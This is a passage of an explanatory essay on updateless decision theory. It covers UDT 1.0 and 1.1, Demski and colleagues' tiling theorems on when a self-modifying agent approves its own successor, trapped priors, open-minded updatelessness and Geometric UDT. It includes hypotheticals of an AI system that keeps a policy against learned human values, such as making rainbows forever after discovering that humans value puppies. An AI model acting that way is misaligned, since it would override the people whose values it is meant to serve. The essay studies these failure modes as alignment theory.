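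Some philosophers think that the adviser and the designer can both be right because they answer different questions. William MacAskill describes a version of CDT that evaluates characters as well as acts. On this version, defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Daniel Herrmann reportedly holds a similar view, on which CDT and EDT are theories of the best act and UDT is a theory of the best policy. Separating the two questions would also fit Lewis's two verdicts on deterrence.

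Those who reject this compromise say that an agent is more than a series of separate decisions. Its decisions share a purpose, and good advice shouldn't set them against one another. On one precise version of this view, a procedure is conflicted if some alternative is better from the standpoint of at least one of the agent's decision points and worse from the standpoint of none. (A variant called Geometric UDT develops a related idea.) By this test, neither procedure in the deterrence dilemma is conflicted. Before the attack, the agent prefers the procedure that retaliates, because the expected harm is 1 rather than 50. After the attack, it prefers the one that holds back, because the harm is 50 rather than 100. To conclude that the agent should retaliate, one has to give the earlier point of view priority over the later one, which Lewis and the causal theorists refuse to do.

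## An updateless agent moves from single actions to whole policies

An updateless agent in the nuclear power's position would retaliate without binding itself first, because it is designed to give priority to its earlier point of view. It should therefore not need drugs, time locks or new code. But the first version of updateless decision theory can still give an agent a reason to rewrite itself, because the agent chooses one response at a time, and responses that each look best on their own can add up to a poor policy.

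### The two formulas

The notation is close to that of Demski and colleagues. An observation o includes what the agent now sees and everything it remembers, and A(o) is the set of actions available after o. A policy π assigns an action π(o) to every observation, and Π is the set of all policies. The prior p contains the probabilities the agent held before it observed anything, and u is its utility. Eₚ[u | X] is the utility the agent expects, by its prior, if X is true. The policy the agent follows is σ.

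In UDT 1.0, the agent's response to an observation o is

σ(o) = argmax over a in A(o) of Eₚ[u | σ(o) = a].

"Argmax" means the option that makes the expression after it as large as possible. For each available action, the agent supposes that its policy responds to o with that action and calculates its expected utility over every world in its prior, including worlds where it never observes o. The observation determines which part of the policy the agent is choosing, but it doesn't change the probabilities of the worlds. In counterfactual mugging, the worlds where the coin lands tails therefore keep their total probability of one half after the agent sees heads.

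In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses everything together:

σ = argmax over π in Π of Eₚ[u | σ = π].

An updateless agent considers complete policies instead of single actions. It supposes that it follows each policy in turn and picks the one with the highest expected utility. When an observation arrives, the agent looks up the chosen policy's response to it.

Both definitions look circular, because σ appears on both sides of each. Demski and colleagues resolve this with quines, programs that can refer to their own source code. While the agent is still calculating, it reads σ(o) = a as "I do a in this situation". It can suppose this for several actions in turn without contradicting anything it knows.

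### Two buttons

Dai noticed in 2010 that UDT 1.0 gets several problems wrong, all of which require the agent to coordinate with itself. In a simple example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks an agent to press either a red or a green button. She then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. She pays $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules throughout.

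The best policy is to press green twice, but a UDT 1.0 agent chooses each press separately. Let q be the probability, by its prior, that its other press is green, and suppose that q is the same whichever button it presses now. Pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). The agent presses red when

10q < 5(1 − q), which means q < 1/3.

If q is 0.2, for example, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4, so the agent presses red both times and ends up with $5. Better self-knowledge wouldn't help, because the agent was right to expect that it probably wouldn't press green. If it knew its own habits, it would set q to zero, and green would look worthless. An agent that starts with q above one third presses green twice, and its expectation is also accurate.

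A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and picks green twice whatever it expected of itself beforehand.

UDT 1.0 goes wrong here only because the agent can tell the two presses apart. If they looked identical, the agent would choose a single response to a single observation. Green would be worth $10 and red $5, so it would press green. The agent's beliefs about correlation also matter. If it thinks that, whichever button it presses now, there is a 90% chance that it presses the same one the other time, then green is worth $9 and red $4.50, so it presses green. A UDT 1.0 agent can therefore coordinate with itself if its prior links the two presses strongly enough, but the formula doesn't guarantee such a prior.

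### Why UDT 1.0 would adopt UDT 1.1

Suppose the agent can install UDT 1.1 before the first press. If it knows it would otherwise press red twice, it expects $10 with the new procedure and $5 without it, so it would pay up to $5 for the change. UDT 1.0 can recommend the rewrite because it is a single action, chosen after one observation, that determines both presses and so leaves the agent nothing to coordinate.

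A narrower patch that makes the agent press green twice would work equally well in this problem. But UDT 1.1 is more useful to an agent that doesn't know which coordination problems it will meet, much as son-of-CDT is more useful to a causal agent than a clause about Newcomb's problem. Unlike son-of-CDT, UDT 1.1 has no equivalent of the 7am exception, because the old and new procedures use the same prior and neither treats the time of the rewrite as special.

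The step also meets the performance standard when judged by the agent's own prior, because UDT 1.1 can always choose the policy UDT 1.0 would have produced. An observer with different probabilities might disagree. *Coherent Care* points out that a decision problem doesn't supply the prior, so the agent has to supply its own. UDT therefore defines a best procedure for each suitable problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them.

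Computation is the other obstacle. With 20 possible observations and two actions for each, a UDT 1.0 agent would have to evaluate 40 actions to work out its response to every observation, while a UDT 1.1 agent would have to compare 2²⁰ (1,048,576) policies. Demski and colleagues don't think anyone could build a powerful agent that settles every response in one big calculation. An agent with limited computing time might sensibly keep UDT 1.0 and patch it only where coordination is likely to fail.

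### Self-modification and the effective policy

To find out whether an updateless agent would want to change again, Demski and colleagues need a formal account of self-modification. They call an observation paired with a response a policy-point. Each self-modifying action comes with a list of the policy-points it forces on the agent, and has a look-alike that changes nothing. For a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron, the look-alike is pretending to solder so well that no outside observer could tell.

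The button problem can illustrate this if the agent has another option at the first press, "solder", which is to press green and solder a wire so that its second press will be green too. If the agent's policy is to solder at the first press and press red at the second, its second press will still be green, because the soldering overrides that part of the policy.

The effective policy describes what such an agent outwardly does. To find it, one replaces the self-modifying action with its look-alike and changes the policy to include the responses that the self-modification forces. Here, the effective policy is to press green while pretending to solder, then press green again. If a forced response is itself self-modifying, one repeats the procedure until no self-modification remains.

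This only works if the process always ends in a single answer. Demski and colleagues therefore exclude endless loops of modifications, and pairs of modifications whose combined result depends on which takes effect first. In their formalism, self-modifications also always succeed, and what they change can't depend on the current policy. They used it partly to avoid an explicit notion of time or causation, and they aren't convinced it is the best way to do that.

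They can now state their fairness premise, Policy Fairness, exactly. If two policies π₁ and π₂ have the same effective policy, then

Eₚ[u | σ = π₁] = Eₚ[u | σ = π₂].

Earlier work on self-modifying agents made a similar assumption, which *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls modification independence. Under it, the agent's utility depends only on what it does in the world and what it perceives, and its predictions about what it will perceive next ignore any changes it has made to itself. The paper argues that this is reasonable if the environment can't respond directly to the agent's internals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) applies the assumption to the true probabilities as well as the agent's own.

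One could instead give the agent a utility function that penalizes self-modification. The 2016 paper describes this as unnecessary and somewhat harmful, because some rewrites are useful. For example, a rewrite might produce the same behaviour with less computing time. It may be hard to write a utility function that allows only such changes.

Policy Fairness compares expected utilities under the agent's prior, so it also excludes Finnveden's game between Alice and Bob, where only the payoffs were fair.

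### UDT 1.1 has no wish to change

Theorem 1 states that, under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. This is because every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that leads to the same outward behaviour without self-modification. By Policy Fairness, the agent expects the same utility from both.

In the button problem, the agent can either solder or press green twice. Both are worth $10, so it has no reason to prefer one over the other. The theorem allows such ties, so whether an agent in this position modifies itself depends on how it breaks them.

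The step from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1 therefore also meets the standard of approval by the new procedure. Demski and colleagues still find the theorem unsatisfying, because a single maximisation chooses the whole policy and leaves no separate decision points at which one stage of the agent could trust or distrust another. The agent has already made its later choices, so it doesn't want to change them. Even if it repeats the calculation each time it acts, it never has to think seriously about its other selves.

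Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued in 2013 that a tiling result should cover the harder case of an agent that can't predict what its successor will do, a requirement they called the Vingean principle. Such an agent has to base its trust on general facts about the successor, such as the rule it follows and its aims. Similarly, someone might hand a game of chess to a stronger player, knowing that the player wants to win and is good at winning, but not knowing which moves the player will make.

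*Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's invitation to work with him on tiling, explains why this is difficult for agents that reason with probabilities. Researchers first needed a way for such an agent to have beliefs about itself. One solution, reflective oracles, lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself, which Demski compares to prophecy. An agent can then represent its successor, but only by foreseeing everything the successor will do, which makes trust easy.

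UDT 1.0 is a better candidate for a Vingean result. When the agent chooses one response, it may be uncertain about all the others, so it can sensibly consider leaving them to its later self.

### A first theorem for UDT 1.0

The button problem shows that no such theorem can hold without further assumptions. An agent that expects to press red next time values soldering at $10 and pressing red at $5 or less, so it strictly prefers to modify itself.

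Theorem 2 excludes such problems with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's own policy σ, Policy Coordination requires that, for every observation o, the agent's prior also rate the single action π(o) at least as highly as σ(o). The agent therefore can't be stuck with a policy that no single change would improve when a better policy exists. With q below one third, the button problem violates the assumption, because pressing green twice is the better policy but each green press looks worse than red. With q above one third, the agent already presses green twice, and the assumption holds. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so whether the assumption holds depends on the agent's beliefs.

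If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did after some observation o. It would then take that action, so its policy σ would involve self-modification. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of σ is as good as σ. By Policy Coordination, the agent must consider the action that the effective version prescribes at o at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective version contains no self-modification, so the agent's preference wasn't strict.

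Demski and colleagues criticize this result too. They want to explain how features of a decision procedure could justify an agent's trust in itself, but in Theorem 2 the trust comes almost directly from what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

### A theorem about an agent that can't foresee its choices

Theorem 3 has the same conclusion for UDT 1.0, but the agent reaches it by reasoning about its own decision rule. Let m be a self-modifying action available after observation o. V(a) is the utility the agent expects, by its prior, if it responds to o with a, and V(a, b) is the utility it expects if it also responds to some other observation o′ with b. The proof shows that V(m) is no greater than V(a) when a is the best ordinary action, meaning the best action that doesn't modify the agent.

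Under Limited Self-Modification, m changes exactly one policy-point by forcing a response f to a different observation o′, and f must be an ordinary action. The proof can therefore handle two observations at a time without following a chain of further modifications.

Fine-Grained Fairness then allows the agent to replace the modification with ordinary behaviour. If fake(m) is the look-alike of m, the assumption is that

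V(m) = V(fake(m), f).

Soldering, for example, must be worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then pressing green of one's own accord. (This is the condition that came up in the dispute over son-of-EDT.) Since fake(m) and f are one particular pair of responses, they can't be worth more than the best pair:

V(fake(m), f) ≤ max over a and b of V(a, b),

where a is always an ordinary action.

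So far the agent has compared specific responses, such as green and red. But it doesn't know what it will do at o′, so it has to move from a specific response to a description of one. Faith in Joint Argmax makes this possible. Let b₁ be short for "whichever response to o′ belongs to the best pair". The agent may not know which response that is, but it must expect to do at least as well with b₁ as it would with the best specific pair:

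max over a and b of V(a, b) ≤ max over a of V(a, b₁).

A UDT 1.0 agent doesn't look for the best pair when it reaches o′. It picks the response that looks best on its own, which can be called b₂. Action Coordination is the assumption that the agent is certain b₁ and b₂ are the same response, whatever that response is. The proof can therefore exchange one for the other:

max over a of V(a, b₁) = max over a of V(a, b₂).

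The last assumption, Knowledge of Decision Procedure, is that the agent is certain it follows UDT 1.0. It then already believes that it will respond to o′ with b₂, so supposing this adds nothing to what it believes:

max over a of V(a, b₂) = max over a of V(a).

The chain runs from V(m) to the value of the best ordinary action without ever decreasing, so m can't be strictly better.

The chain can break in the button problem. Suppose an agent is sure it will press red the second time. Soldering and the best pair of presses are each worth $10 to it. Faith in Joint Argmax holds if the agent can work out that the best pair is green and green. But UDT 1.0 will pick red at the second press, which limits the agent to at most $5. The value drops from $10 to $5 at Action Coordination, so the agent would rather solder.

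Theorem 3 therefore still excludes by assumption the problem that gives UDT 1.0 a reason to change. It does improve on Theorem 2, because Action Coordination compares responses to two observations at a time rather than whole policies, and the result now relies partly on the agent's knowledge of its own rule.

An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, requires a kind of coordination that is simpler but much harder to satisfy. Learning one of its own responses must never change which response the agent thinks is best elsewhere. Even an agent that confidently presses green twice would violate this condition, because if it learned that its other press was red, red would become the best choice now. The agent does satisfy the condition in the main text, since green is both its best single press and part of the best pair.

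### How much the agent must know about itself

Demski and colleagues count Theorem 3 as a Vingean result because the agent only has to know that its actions will follow from UDT 1.0, not which actions it will take. But they admit that Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

An agent could reasonably believe that a maximising rule picks the best option available. Faith in Joint Argmax is a stronger condition. It requires the agent's estimate of how well the rule will do to be at least as high as it would be if the agent knew which option the rule would pick. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The condition allows the agent to overestimate the value of its later choice but not to underestimate it.

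Suppose a button-presser is sure its second press will be the best one, but it hasn't finished the calculation and is only 90% confident that the best one is green. Pressing green now and leaving the second press to its later self is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, while soldering is worth $10. The agent would therefore pay up to $1 to force a choice it will probably make anyway, and Faith in Joint Argmax fails by that $1. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned draft, notes that the proof uses this assumption only once, so any shortfall carries over to the conclusion without growing.

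Few agents would have trouble with this sum, but an agent with hard decisions ahead will often be unsure what its own rule will recommend. An agent that is unsure may want to settle its later choices now, before it has done the thinking needed to make them well.

The agent also needs an unusual ability to reason about itself. Faith in Joint Argmax and Action Coordination both place one expected value inside another, so the agent must assign probabilities to the results of its own probability calculations. In 2013, Christiano and several collaborators devised a framework in which an agent can do this without contradiction. Demski and colleagues think a version of their theorem within that framework would be an improvement but still unrealistic, because no feasible computation could carry it out. A real UDT 1.0 agent might confirm Knowledge of Decision Procedure by reading its own code, but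 it could not check the other assumptions about its beliefs in a similar way.

Limited Self-Modification is also a severe restriction. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* gives its agent unlimited power to change itself, on the grounds that a worst-case guarantee for such an agent also covers weaker ones. Theorem 3 covers only agents with limited power to modify themselves. Demski and colleagues expect to relax the limit considerably, but think some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. If a modification changes an agent's responses forever, the agent will never have seen all the consequences, so it can't learn whether modifications of that kind are good.

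### An agent can be content with a poor policy

All three theorems give conditions under which an agent has no strict preference for changing itself. An agent can meet those conditions even if it could have a much better procedure.

Suppose, for example, that the agent in the button problem presses three times, and the experimenter pays $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing otherwise. The agent is sure that it will press red each time. Changing one press to green would therefore earn it nothing, and so would soldering, which produces two greens and a red. Red is the best single press and also part of the best pair, so this agent can satisfy all five assumptions of Theorem 3. It doesn't want to modify itself in the ways the theorem allows, and it collects $5 instead of the $10 it could have had.

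If the same agent could force all three presses with one rewrite, it would. It is content only because it can change so little. A theorem that allowed larger modifications would need a stronger coordination assumption to exclude this agent, so it would apply to fewer agents.

An agent may also fail to reach UDT 1.1 when it can install it. Suppose two machines in separate rooms each press a button once, for the original payoffs, and each can rewrite only itself. A machine that installs UDT 1.1 will press green, but under its prior the other machine presses green with probability q whatever this one does. Installing UDT 1.1 then has an expected payoff of 10q, and keeping UDT 1.0 and pressing red has an expected payoff of 5(1 − q). If q is below one third, the machine declines the upgrade for the same reason it would have pressed red. It would accept if it thought its own upgrade made the other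 machine's upgrade likely enough.

UDT 1.0 is still in a better position than CDT, since Soares and Fallenstein concluded that self-modifying systems that approximate CDT would not converge on a satisfactory procedure. A UDT 1.0 agent approves of the stronger procedure whenever a single rewrite can settle all the choices that need coordinating. The tiling theorems don't cover whether the agent gets a chance to make such a rewrite, which depends on its circumstances.

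### When any action might disrupt the agent

*Understanding Trust* puts self-modifying actions in a separate class, with known effects that never fail. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops this division. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation.

This is closer to a real machine's situation. A robot may botch the soldering, or knock a wire loose while reaching for a button. In the earlier formalism, soldering always works and reaching for a button never does damage. The later approach treats both as actions that might interfere with the robot's later choices, and it doesn't require a list of which responses each action changes.

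An agent's attitude to disruption can also show whether it trusts itself. Suppose a button-presser has just pressed green, and a fault would make its second press random. The fault lowers its expected payoff from $10 to $5 if it was going to press green again, but raises it from $0 to $5 if it was going to press red. An agent that trusts its later self would therefore pay to prevent the fault, while one that doesn't might pay to cause it.

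The paper's title refers to an idea from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. According to *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (abramdemski, 2025), Garrabrant heard a talk about the tiling work and suggested that the theorems might improve if instances of UDT could communicate with one another. The first informal proof sketch turned out to be wrong, as did several drafts of a formal version. Demski describes the result as an incremental improvement.

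A message could help in the original button problem. Suppose the agent can leave itself a note of which button it pressed first. At the second press, the agent then has two possible observations, one for each note. Its response to a note reading "green" matters only in worlds where the first press was green, and in those worlds a second green press earns $10 while a red one earns nothing. As long as the prior gives those worlds some probability, UDT 1.0 recommends green after that note. Similarly, it recommends red after a note reading "red".

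At the first press, an agent that knows it follows UDT 1.0 can foresee that pressing green will lead to a second green and $10, and pressing red to a second red and $5, so it presses green. It gets the full $10 without adopting UDT 1.1 or modifying itself in any other way. But the note has to reach the later self before that self acts, so it would not help two machines that must press at the same moment.

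## An updateless agent with poor starting beliefs

An updateless agent judges every change to itself using its prior, and none of the theorems about UDT requires that prior to be good. An agent with a poor prior may see clear evidence that another procedure would work better and still decline to adopt it, because the evidence doesn't change the probabilities the agent uses to compare procedures.

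This problem is easy to miss in thought experiments, where we are told that the coin is fair and assume the agent's prior agrees. A real agent has to get its prior from somewhere. It could start with a broad one, which gives some weight to a vast range of possible worlds, and then learn which world it is in, but that normally means updating.

Mathematical beliefs are harder still, because a reasoner with limited computing time can't start out knowing everything that follows from what it believes. Demski and colleagues point out that the reasoner's probabilities can be almost anything before it has had time to think, so the commitments it would have made then are basically arbitrary.

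### When an updateless agent follows the evidence

A poor prior doesn't always do harm, because an updateless agent often acts just as it would if it had updated. Demski and colleagues show this with a version of counterfactual mugging that includes evidence. Omega uses a biased coin, and the agent starts out believing that every possible bias is equally likely. Before the flip that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration flips. The stakes are still $10 and $100, and the agent follows UDT 1.1.

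In Version A, when the coin lands tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done on heads after the same demonstration flips. Let p be the probability of heads given those flips. Paying is the better policy when

−10p + 100(1 − p) > 0, which means p < 10/11, or about 0.909.

If the agent starts by treating every bias as equally likely, then after k heads in n flips it assigns another head probability p = (k + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in eight flips, p is 9/10 and a policy of paying gains $1 on average. After nine in nine, p is 10/11 and the policy breaks even. After ten in ten, p is 11/12 and the policy loses about 83 cents on average, so the agent refuses. The agent learns from the demonstration flips as an ordinary learner would and ignores only the result of the final flip.

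In Version B, Omega considers every set of demonstration flips the agent might have seen. On tails, it pays $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would hand over the $10. Suppose the agent sees ten heads in ten flips, which had a prior probability of 1/11. A policy of paying after this run raises the chance of Omega's payment by 1/11 in every world where the final flip is tails. Those worlds have a prior probability of one half, so the policy gains 0.5 × $100/11, or $4.55. It costs $10 × 1/12, or $0.83, because 1/12 is the prior probability of eleven heads in a row. The agent should therefore pay, and a similar calculation shows that it should pay after any other run, whatever the evidence.

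The two versions differ in which worlds the agent's choice affects. In Version A, its response to ten heads matters only in worlds where it sees ten heads, so the other worlds have no bearing on which response it prefers. In Version B, the same response also affects what Omega pays after every other run. Demski and colleagues write that UDT "behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to." It acts as if it had updated on an observation whenever, according to its prior, its response affects neither how likely the other observations are nor what happens after them.

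### When the prior supplies a bad reason

A broad prior can give an updateless agent many bad reasons for choosing a policy. Suppose an agent's prior gives a one-in-a-million chance that it is in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and richly reward any visitor whose policy for Earth is to act as an updating agent would. The agent is actually on Earth, where Omega offers it the plain counterfactual mugging. A policy of paying is worth $45 on Earth. But if the lizards' reward is worth more than about $45 million, refusing is the better policy under the agent's prior, so it refuses.

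The agent can see that it is on Earth. An updating agent would then stop thinking about the lizards, but an updateless agent always gives them the same weight. The lizards' offer is also fair by the updateless standard, because it depends only on what the agent would do.

Updating agents can have strange priors too. A person might be convinced that a god who never intervenes in the world will reward her after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. But an updating agent can at least respond to any evidence against such a god. An updateless agent may have the same problem, and it can also be certain that a possibility is false and still act for its sake.

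A better objection is that strange possibilities may cancel out. For every world that rewards updating, the prior may include a similar one that punishes it. People who worry about Lizard World concede that it won't distort every choice. But they doubt that everything cancels, and they expect many choices to be distorted if the agent has a broad prior that wasn't designed with this problem in mind.

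Suppose the agent could install a successor that uses the same rule with a better prior, one without lizards. The successor would do better on Earth, so the step meets the performance standard there, and the successor would be content with its new prior. But the agent judges the step by its old prior, by which it would forfeit the lizards' reward, so it declines. A reason based on the agent's prior is good only if that prior describes the world reasonably well, which limits the defense that UDT ignores evidence only when it has a good reason to.

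### A mugging that uses a digit of pi

In counterlogical mugging, Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. The agent hasn't calculated the digit and gives each case a probability of one half. When the digit turns out to be even, an updateless agent with this prior pays, although the world in which it would have collected $100 is mathematically impossible.

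An agent betting on a coin can naturally fix its prior just before the toss, but there is no such moment for a mathematical fact, because the digit was always even. The agent therefore again has to decide how much to calculate before it commits. Committing too early can make a bad estimate permanent. An agent whose first guess gave an even digit a probability of 95% would refuse to pay, since 95% is above 10/11, and more careful thought could never change its answer. Sandy wanted to freeze her mathematical estimates so that Omega would bet with her, but this would also have frozen any mistakes in them.

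Suppose Omega comes back every week to ask for $10, always with the same digit, and would have paid the agent $100 a week if the digit had been odd. By the agent's prior, paying is worth $45 each time. After two years the agent has handed over $1,040, and it has as much reason to pay as it did in the first week. Some people accept this because the weekly offers amount to one large mugging and the agent learns nothing relevant between them. Others think that at some point the agent is wasting money on a world that could never have existed.

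### Revising the prior

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK proposed a less rigid approach called open-minded updatelessness. The agent still doesn't update on ordinary observations, such as how a coin landed. It revises its prior only when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, or when reflection changes its mind about the principles for setting a prior. It then does what it would have wanted to commit to if it had started with the revised prior. Such an agent would still pay in plain counterfactual mugging, but it might stop obeying the lizards if it came to accept a principle that gave them far less weight.

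The main argument for this approach is that nobody knows exactly what their own prior is. Suppose designers want to build an updateless AI system that uses the human prior, which they have narrowed down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂. The system will be able to work out which one is right. The designers would surely want it to update on the answer, because a policy that compromises between the two might be a catastrophe if P₁ is right. People who are still working out what to believe are in the same position as the system, so they have the same reason to leave their priors open to revision.

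Alice can expect Bob's beliefs to be more accurate than hers if he has seen more than she has. She can also expect this of her own later beliefs, but she can't adopt those now because she doesn't know in detail what they will be. These expectations are an answer to a strict Bayesian, who may argue that an agent can't do better than trust its own prior because it considers that prior the most accurate description of the world it can give.

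The Bayesian can also answer that if Alice trusts her later beliefs, she can treat them as an observation and plan now for each set of beliefs she might end up with, without ever replacing her prior. This works for an agent with unlimited capacity. A bounded agent's later beliefs may be as large as its present ones or larger, so it can't represent all the possibilities inside its present beliefs. It may take fewer resources to switch to the new beliefs when they arrive.

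Another proposal is to update on everything after a delay. At time t, the agent uses the beliefs it would have after updating on everything it learned up to an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. With a delay of a year, the agent would pay the weekly mugger for a year and then stop. It would still pay in muggings that began recently, but no strange possibility could determine its actions forever.

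An agent that already follows UDT wouldn't approve of this change. According to its prior, it loses $45 every week it refuses to pay, so it would rather keep paying. Nobody has shown that a prior can be rich enough to learn from and free of the traps that would make a delay necessary. One could assume that the agent's choices in one possible world have only limited effects in others, but the weekly mugging violates that assumption, and nothing obvious rules out such cases.

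### Soto's case against relying on updatelessness

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that simply wants to do as well as possible according to its prior. But he thinks updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because of trapped priors and poor coordination.

His argument starts from a trade-off. An agent can make better choices by using a fact it learns, but it may then lose the advantages of having committed itself earlier. For example, an agent that expects a mugging over a digit of pi has a reason not to act on what it learns about that digit, even if the digit would help it elsewhere. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't remove the trade-off. If that decision depends on the information, the agent has already updated, and if it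 doesn't, the agent needs a rule that it chose in ignorance.

The problem of coordination is clearest in the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can hold firm or give way. Suppose each player gets 1 if both give way and loses 10 if both hold firm. If only one holds firm, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If an agent's prior gives a 90% chance that the other player will give way, holding firm is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, and giving way is worth 0.9. If the other player knew that the agent would wait to see what they did, they would hold firm and force the agent to give way. The agent therefore has a reason to commit itself before it learns more. If both players have the same prior and reason in the same way, both commit to holding firm and each loses 10.

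The argument that a policy-chooser can't do worse than an agent that updates holds only when outcomes are scored using the agent's own prior, so it doesn't help here. In the example, each player's prior was badly wrong about the other, and neither could discover this before committing.

The agent's prior could also include the belief that the world is complicated and that the agent has probably missed something important. A participant in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* agrees that this helps, but replies that "eventually your prior needs to end", and that this happens long before the agent knows enough to make any permanent commitment.

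An agent that updates on everything would lose in the original mugging, so these arguments don't imply that it should. Many intermediate procedures update on some kinds of information and not on others. Soto describes them as a lattice rather than a single scale, because two procedures may each use information that the other ignores. He doubts that any simple rule picks out the best one. This also counts against open-minded updatelessness as a complete solution, because an agent can't tell in advance which revisions of its prior are safe. Someone could set up a mugging in which the agent loses by changing its mind about the principles behind its prior, just as it loses in Omega's mugging by updating on a coin.

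His prediction about average performance is an informal judgement that depends on which environments agents actually meet. Agents that update might lose most of what they have to others that exploit them. But the trade-off doesn't depend on his prediction.

### A bargain between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* illustrates the idea of a middle position with an AI system that doesn't know whether humans value rainbows or puppies. Its prior gives each possibility a probability of one half, and it will find out which is true within three seconds of starting up. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Anything else is worth nothing.

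An updateless system handles this well if each hypothesis is only about what happens in its own world. The policy of making whatever humans turn out to value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, more than any other policy, so the system behaves as if it had learned their values.

It may fail if the hypotheses are "nosy neighbors", meaning that under each one, what happens in other possible worlds also matters. For example, under the hypothesis that humans value rainbows, they also value rainbows in the world where humans value puppies. Someone who cares about patterns in a mathematical structure, wherever they occur, has values of this kind. The table gives the expected value of each policy if both worlds count equally.

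| Policy | Only one's own world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, the updateless system always makes rainbows. If humans value puppies, it discovers this within three seconds but still makes rainbows forever. One could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but human values may be nosy.

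*Geometric UDT* instead treats the choice of policy as a negotiation in which each hypothesis has a representative. If the negotiations fail, the system falls back on the policy β that an updating agent would follow. Let U₁(π) be the value of a policy π if humans value rainbows, and U₂(π) its value if they value puppies. The system picks the policy that gives the largest product of gains over the fallback:

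(U₁(π) − U₁(β)) × (U₂(π) − U₂(β)).

This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, which requires that neither side do worse than under the fallback. In the nosy example, the fallback is making what humans value, which gives U₁ = 100 and U₂ = 90. Always making rainbows would raise U₁ to 200 but reduce U₂, the puppy side's utility, to 0, so the requirement rules it out. No policy improves on the fallback for both sides, so the system keeps the fallback.

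Trade becomes possible if we change the example so that each product is twice as easy to make in the other world. Making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world then gives U₁ = 200 and U₂ = 180, so both sides gain. An agent that updated would miss this trade, because after observing its world it would care only about the hypothesis it had confirmed.

The resulting agent still follows UDT, but it uses a "fair" prior instead of its honest one. In the original nosy example, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%. Under that prior, making what humans value is exactly as good as always making rainbows. An ordinary updateless agent wouldn't choose to become this agent, because under its honest prior it would be trading a policy worth 100 for one worth 95. Designers would therefore have to install the fair prior from the start or change the agent themselves.

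A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thinks the ordinary agent is right, arguing that if humans would want the same thing in both worlds, whichever thing it is, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. A reply distinguishes two meanings of the 50% figure. If it describes a real preference for both things, the system should make rainbows. If it describes uncertainty about what humans truly value, always making rainbows risks an avoidable disaster, while the negotiated policy guarantees humans something whatever their values are. The commenter isn't persuaded, because expected value already accounts for that uncertainty. The two sides disagree about whether the guarantee justifies giving up 5 units of expected value.

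The method also has a technical weakness when one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, so that whatever is good on the first is equally bad on the second. No change can benefit both, so at least one factor in the product can never be positive. The system then has no reason to choose a useful trade between other hypotheses over the fallback. Broad sets of hypotheses, like those machine learning tends to produce, will often contain such opposites. *Geometric UDT* suggests negotiating only within a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include the true human values, but doesn't develop the idea.

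### Beliefs that improve with thinking

Researchers often use logical induction, which Garrabrant and several colleagues proposed in 2016, to specify precisely how an agent should revise its mathematical beliefs. Traditional arguments for the laws of probability use a bookmaker. If an agent's beliefs violate those laws, the bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose money on. This is a fair test only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent does. In mathematics it is hard to say what the agent knows, because some consequences of its beliefs take a moment to work out and others take years.

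Logical induction therefore requires only that nobody can easily exploit the agent's beliefs, where "easily" depends on how complicated the betting strategy is and how much computation it needs. The beliefs are like prices in a market where traders buy and sell sentences, and the price of a sentence is its probability. Each day, the market sets prices for a finite list of sentences, and the list grows over time. The agent can make any finite number of mistakes, but it can't forever keep making mistakes of a kind that an efficient program could find.

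This guarantee is about the long run. It doesn't help an updateless agent that fixes its prior on the first day, and it doesn't determine how long the agent should wait before doing so.

### A tiling result and where it breaks down

One tiling result does cover agents that use logical induction. Each day the agent chooses action 0 or action 1, whichever it estimates will give higher utility. A known formula computes that utility from the agent's infinite sequence of actions. The formula is continuous, so a long enough run of early actions fixes the utility almost exactly. The stakes of later choices therefore shrink toward zero, and the proof rescales them each day to compensate.

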